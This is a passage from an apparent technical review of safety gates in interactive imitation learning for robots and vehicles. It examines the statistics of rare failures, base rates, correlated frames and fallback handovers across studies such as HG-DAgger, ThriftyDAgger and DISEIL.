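The vehicle test of HG-DAgger has the same problem, with distance in place of runs. In Kelly and colleagues' totals for the first 5,000 samples from each method, the behaviour cloning and DAgger learners each had one collision in about a kilometre. The HG-DAgger learner had none, so its distance can't be calculated from its collision rate, but it was probably about a kilometre too.

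If collisions happen independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound of

λ = 3/d

or about three collisions per kilometre. The two rival learners had about one. The clean record is thus compatible with a learner three times as dangerous as the ones it beat. Conversely, a learner with a true rate of one collision per kilometre would get through a kilometre unharmed 37 per cent of the time.

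The figures for leaving the road are somewhat stronger evidence. The behaviour cloning learner left the road six times and the HG-DAgger learner never did. If both had the same true rate, the chance of all six departures being the behaviour cloning learner's would be 1 in 64. But the test used only five obstacle layouts, and one difficult layout could have caused several of the departures, so the six may not be independent. Kelly and colleagues treat the results as a reason for further testing on real vehicles.

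More importantly, the test evaluated the trained learner, not a gate. Even a perfect result over a thousand kilometres would have shown that HG-DAgger trains good drivers, which is the fourth measure. It would not have shown whether a threshold on doubt can keep a bad driver safe.

### What 95 per cent accuracy means at 30 decisions a second

Error rates sound better than they are when danger is rare. Suppose a gate is right 95 per cent of the time on dangerous states and 95 per cent of the time on safe ones, and 1 per cent of the states the learner visits are dangerous. Over 10,000 states the expected counts are:

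| | Dangerous states | Safe states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops the learner | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Gate lets the learner act | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 stops, 95 (16 per cent) are warranted. The rest interrupt the learner when its action is safe. Zhang and Cho's simulated car makes 30 decisions a second, so it goes through 10,000 states in 5 minutes and 33 seconds. At that rate, the gate would permit a dangerous action about 54 times an hour and stop the learner needlessly more than 5,000 times an hour.

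The false stops may be acceptable if the gate prevents a crash, so the five false permits are more serious. If the gate were right 99.9 per cent of the time on both kinds of state, it would still permit about one dangerous action an hour. None of the learned gates in the table has come close to that accuracy in a published test.

The share of stops that are warranted also falls as the learner improves, even if the gate's error rates stay the same. Once only 0.1 per cent of states are dangerous, the gate stops the learner correctly 9.5 times and incorrectly about 500 times in every 10,000 states, so fewer than one stop in fifty is warranted. A person who answers those requests will probably start to dismiss them, including the warranted ones.

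A second check on each alarm can reduce false stops. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a method that first flags anything unusual and then uses a vision-language model to judge whether it is a failure. The robot should stop for a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron, but not for someone walking past in the background. On a real soldering task, the second step removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. Suppose such a filter removed 90 per cent of the false stops in the table above and 2 per cent of the correct ones. The share of warranted stops would rise from 16 to 65 per cent, but the false permits would go up from 5 to about 7. That is an excellent trade for a robot that can only drop unbreakable objects, but it may well be a bad one for a car.

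### Successive steps are not separate trials

A gate that makes 10,000 decisions at 30 frames a second has been through fewer than 10,000 independent tests, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the gate misses a cyclist in one frame, it will most likely miss the same cyclist in the frames that follow.

The 100 dangerous states in the example could have come from 20 encounters of five frames each. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the gate misses five of those frames. If it misses the first frame in each of five encounters, it reacts a thirtieth of a second late five times, which hardly matters. If it misses all five frames of a single encounter, the car may crash. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing a whole encounter would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, but it could really be one in twenty.

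Correlation also shrinks the amount of evidence in a test. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent observations as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames in each clip, and ρ the correlation between frames of the same clip. Take 10,000 frames in 100 clips of 100 frames, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 10,000 / 50.5, or just under 200. Confidence intervals computed from all 10,000 frames would be about seven times too narrow.

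Counting whole runs avoids most of this, so the better failure-detection studies do it. But it ignores the fact that a long run offers more opportunities for alarms and accidents than a short one. For a vehicle, the most useful unit is probably the encounter with a hazard, reported with the number of encounters per kilometre. HG-DAgger scored its threshold pixel by pixel on a map of free and occupied road. Neighbouring pixels are even less independent than neighbouring frames, so the 40 layouts are a better measure of the test's size than the number of pixels.

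### Why error rates change when the learner does

A gate's error rate depends on the learner as well as the gate. Retraining the learner changes which states it visits and which of its actions are dangerous, so the error rate can change even if the gate stays the same.

A gate can miss a larger share of dangerous moments as the learner improves. Suppose a gate catches 99 per cent of dangerous moments on sharp bends but only half of those during overtaking. In the first round, the learner gets into 900 dangerous moments on bends and 100 while overtaking. The gate misses 9 on bends and 50 while overtaking, or 5.9 per cent overall. Because the gate calls the expert on nearly every bad bend, the learner gets plenty of demonstrations there and soon handles bends well. By the third round, the learner has 25 dangerous moments on bends and, in the worst case, still 100 while overtaking. The gate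 now misses about 50 of the 125, or 40 per cent.

The learner gets into danger only an eighth as often, but the number of dangers the gate misses has fallen only from 59 to 50. When a gate also selects the training data, training tends to fix the problems the gate can detect and leave the others. SafeDAgger is especially prone to this because it keeps only the frames that its classifier marks unsafe. The miss rate would then be much lower in the first round than in the last, and an average over all rounds would hide the increase.

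SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and AIM retrain the gate as the learner changes, so runs without a failure in earlier rounds are only weak evidence about the current learner and gate. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of five rounds would take about 300 such runs per round, or 1,500 in all.

False stops also change during training. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* compares AIM with ThriftyDAgger on a toy road with a few traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM requested the expert only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger did so along almost the whole straight. After 4,000 steps, AIM's learner needed no help, while ThriftyDAgger still requested the expert beside the cones and the roadblock. Many of those requests look unnecessary, but the illustration doesn't establish this, because ThriftyDAgger's learner never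 drove those stretches alone.

The remedy is to publish the measures for each round. Menda and colleagues tracked the failure rate, the size of the permitted set and the learner's ability together in their pendulum experiment. Under the doubt rule, the permitted set grew from round to round without any failures. These results are much more reassuring than a single total, even though they come from only 30 repetitions.

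### Protection hides the evidence

Real robots also supply less evidence than simulated ones because they provide few failures to learn from. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had at most 11 failures on a real task with a stove and 14 on one with cups. To test whether this explained its weaker results, the researchers drew equally small samples from simulated episodes of another policy. The monitor's median area under the curve was still between 0.86 and 1.00 in simulation, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the same kind of monitor on the robot.

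They attribute the difference to how much of each failure the recordings contain. A human operator stopped failing attempts on the real robot early, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in a failed attempt, about two seconds, came after the failure began. The simulator did not cut failures short. The two comparisons also differ in policy and tasks, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

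A good operator may make it harder to build a good monitor, because stopping failures early leaves fewer complete failures to learn from. Safety critics have the same problem, since they need examples of the violations that a gate prevents. This doesn't justify letting a robot cause damage to collect data, but detection rates from simulators, where failures are long and complete, are likely to be too optimistic for supervised hardware.

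### Five gates under equal conditions

Almost every result in the table comes from the people who invented the gate. They have more reason to tune their own method well than the methods they compare it with, as with SafeDAgger's threshold in the ThriftyDAgger experiments. Comparisons by outsiders are therefore valuable.

Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, compare five gates with their own method, which sorts a learner's failures into recurring types and requests an expert demonstration aimed at one type. They have an interest in their own method, which locates failures in a way borrowed from Diff-DAgger, one of the five gates, but they had little reason to favor any of the other four. Within each setting, every method had the same network, starting demonstrations and expert, and a budget of 20 further demonstrations. The study covered five simulated tasks, each with the exact state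 or images as the learner's input, and repeated each robot task five times.

Khanal and colleagues also ran a control without any gate. In each round it picked one of the learner's recorded failures at random and had the expert correct it. The control covered three of the ten settings: a small grid maze, pushing a T-shaped block, and opening a door. The figures are success rates in per cent on new starting positions, after training:

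| Method | Grid maze, images | Block pushing, state | Door, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20 demonstrations | 47.0 | 46.2 | 43.1 |
| Random recorded failure | 89.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| SafeDAgger | 88.8 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| DropoutDAgger | 88.4 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 88.8 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 88.7 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Diff-DAgger | – | 94.1 | 84.2 |
| DISEIL | 91.3 | 96.1 | 88.6 |

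Most of the improvement came from having 20 more demonstrations, however the method chose them. The four older gates beat the random control by at most 3.6 points, and in the maze they were slightly behind it. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since the standard errors for these gates were up to 3.2 points on block pushing and 4.9 on the door. Diff-DAgger on block pushing is the clear exception.

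The random control has an advantage over a gate, however, because it draws only from episodes that have already failed, while a gate has to decide during an episode without knowing how it will end. A test of a gate's timing would still need takeovers at random moments.

The comparison also casts doubt on some of the large differences in earlier papers. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts and SafeDAgger's in 24. In the ten settings of the new study, the two were never more than 2.2 points apart. The new result is not a failed replication, because the tasks are different and Khanal and colleagues count whole demonstrations where Hoque and colleagues counted training steps. But the earlier 49-point gap was probably due in part to the task and the tuning.

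The AIM study is a second comparison of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger by researchers with no stake in which did better. The two again performed almost equally, with differences well within the spread between training runs. The study averages the best version of the learner from each training run, which somewhat inflates every method's results.

Diff-DAgger has the strongest evidence that it chooses what to teach better than the older gates. It had the highest success rate of the five gates in six of the eight robot settings, tied for the highest in one, and came second to ThriftyDAgger in the other, where every gate was above 99 per cent. All five gates were tested in simulation, mostly with programs as the experts, and the tests measured only performance after training.

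This comparison did not measure harm, although the setup would have produced a lot of it. DISEIL and its random control let the learner practise without protection and collect its failures. In one setting for which Khanal and colleagues give the numbers, the learner failed 42 times in the first round and twice in the twentieth. On a real robot, getting the first demonstration would have required 42 failures. A method can therefore perform best in this comparison and still be unusable as a safety gate. This is not a criticism of DISEIL, which is not presented as a safety gate.

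### Handovers that cause failures

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback does better than the learner would have. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares results with and without the gate, so readers can check whether the fallback helped. The gate estimates how critical a situation is and, above a threshold, hands control from the ordinary policy to a specialist. It works on trained policies, not during learning.

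In 137 episodes of one simulated test, the gate handed control to a specialist trained on randomly collected data. The handover turned 19 of the ordinary policy's failures into successes and 15 of its successes into failures. The outcome of the other 103 episodes did not change. The net gain of four episodes could easily be chance.

On a physical robot, 8.5 per cent of attempts failed when the gate used that specialist as its fallback, and 3.7 per cent failed with a better-trained one. The gate and its threshold were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the fallback. Many of the simulated results for learned gates come from studies in which a program takes over instantly and flawlessly, so they leave out failures caused by the fallback. With human experts the problem may be smaller, because people are good at rescuing a fumbled grasp, or larger, because they are slow.

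### The case for using a gate anyway

The evidence that gates reduce harm is much better than the evidence for any particular failure rate. In simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues' walking robot fell about three times as often without its safety critic, and Oh and colleagues' filtered car had fewer violations than the unfiltered one, even with the weaker of two filters. Relative claims like these need fewer runs. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 200 runs with each method, whereas showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes thousands.

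A partial reduction is also worth having. A gate that catches half of the dangerous states, and has a competent fallback, halves the number left to luck or other protection. If an independent force limit or safety driver catches nine in ten of the dangerous states that the gate in the base-rate example misses, one dangerous state in 200 gets through.

The benefit of a gate disappears if people respond to it by taking more risks. If a gate removes 95 per cent of the danger and the team therefore lets the robot practise unattended for twenty times as long, there will be as many accidents as before. The team may also have sent away the person who would have pressed the emergency stop. For now, it seems sensible to set speeds, forces and supervision as if there were no gate.

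Running a gate under independent protection also produces data that the published studies lack. Suppose a safety driver steps in during 30 of 1,000 training runs, and there are no crashes. The lack of crashes shows only that the crash rate with both the gate and the driver is below about 0.3 per cent per run. The 30 interventions are evidence about the gate alone, which let the learner get into trouble in about 3 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 4 per cent. Some of those interventions will have been unnecessary because drivers are cautious, but an experimenter can replay the moments before each one in a simulator to see which would have led to a crash.
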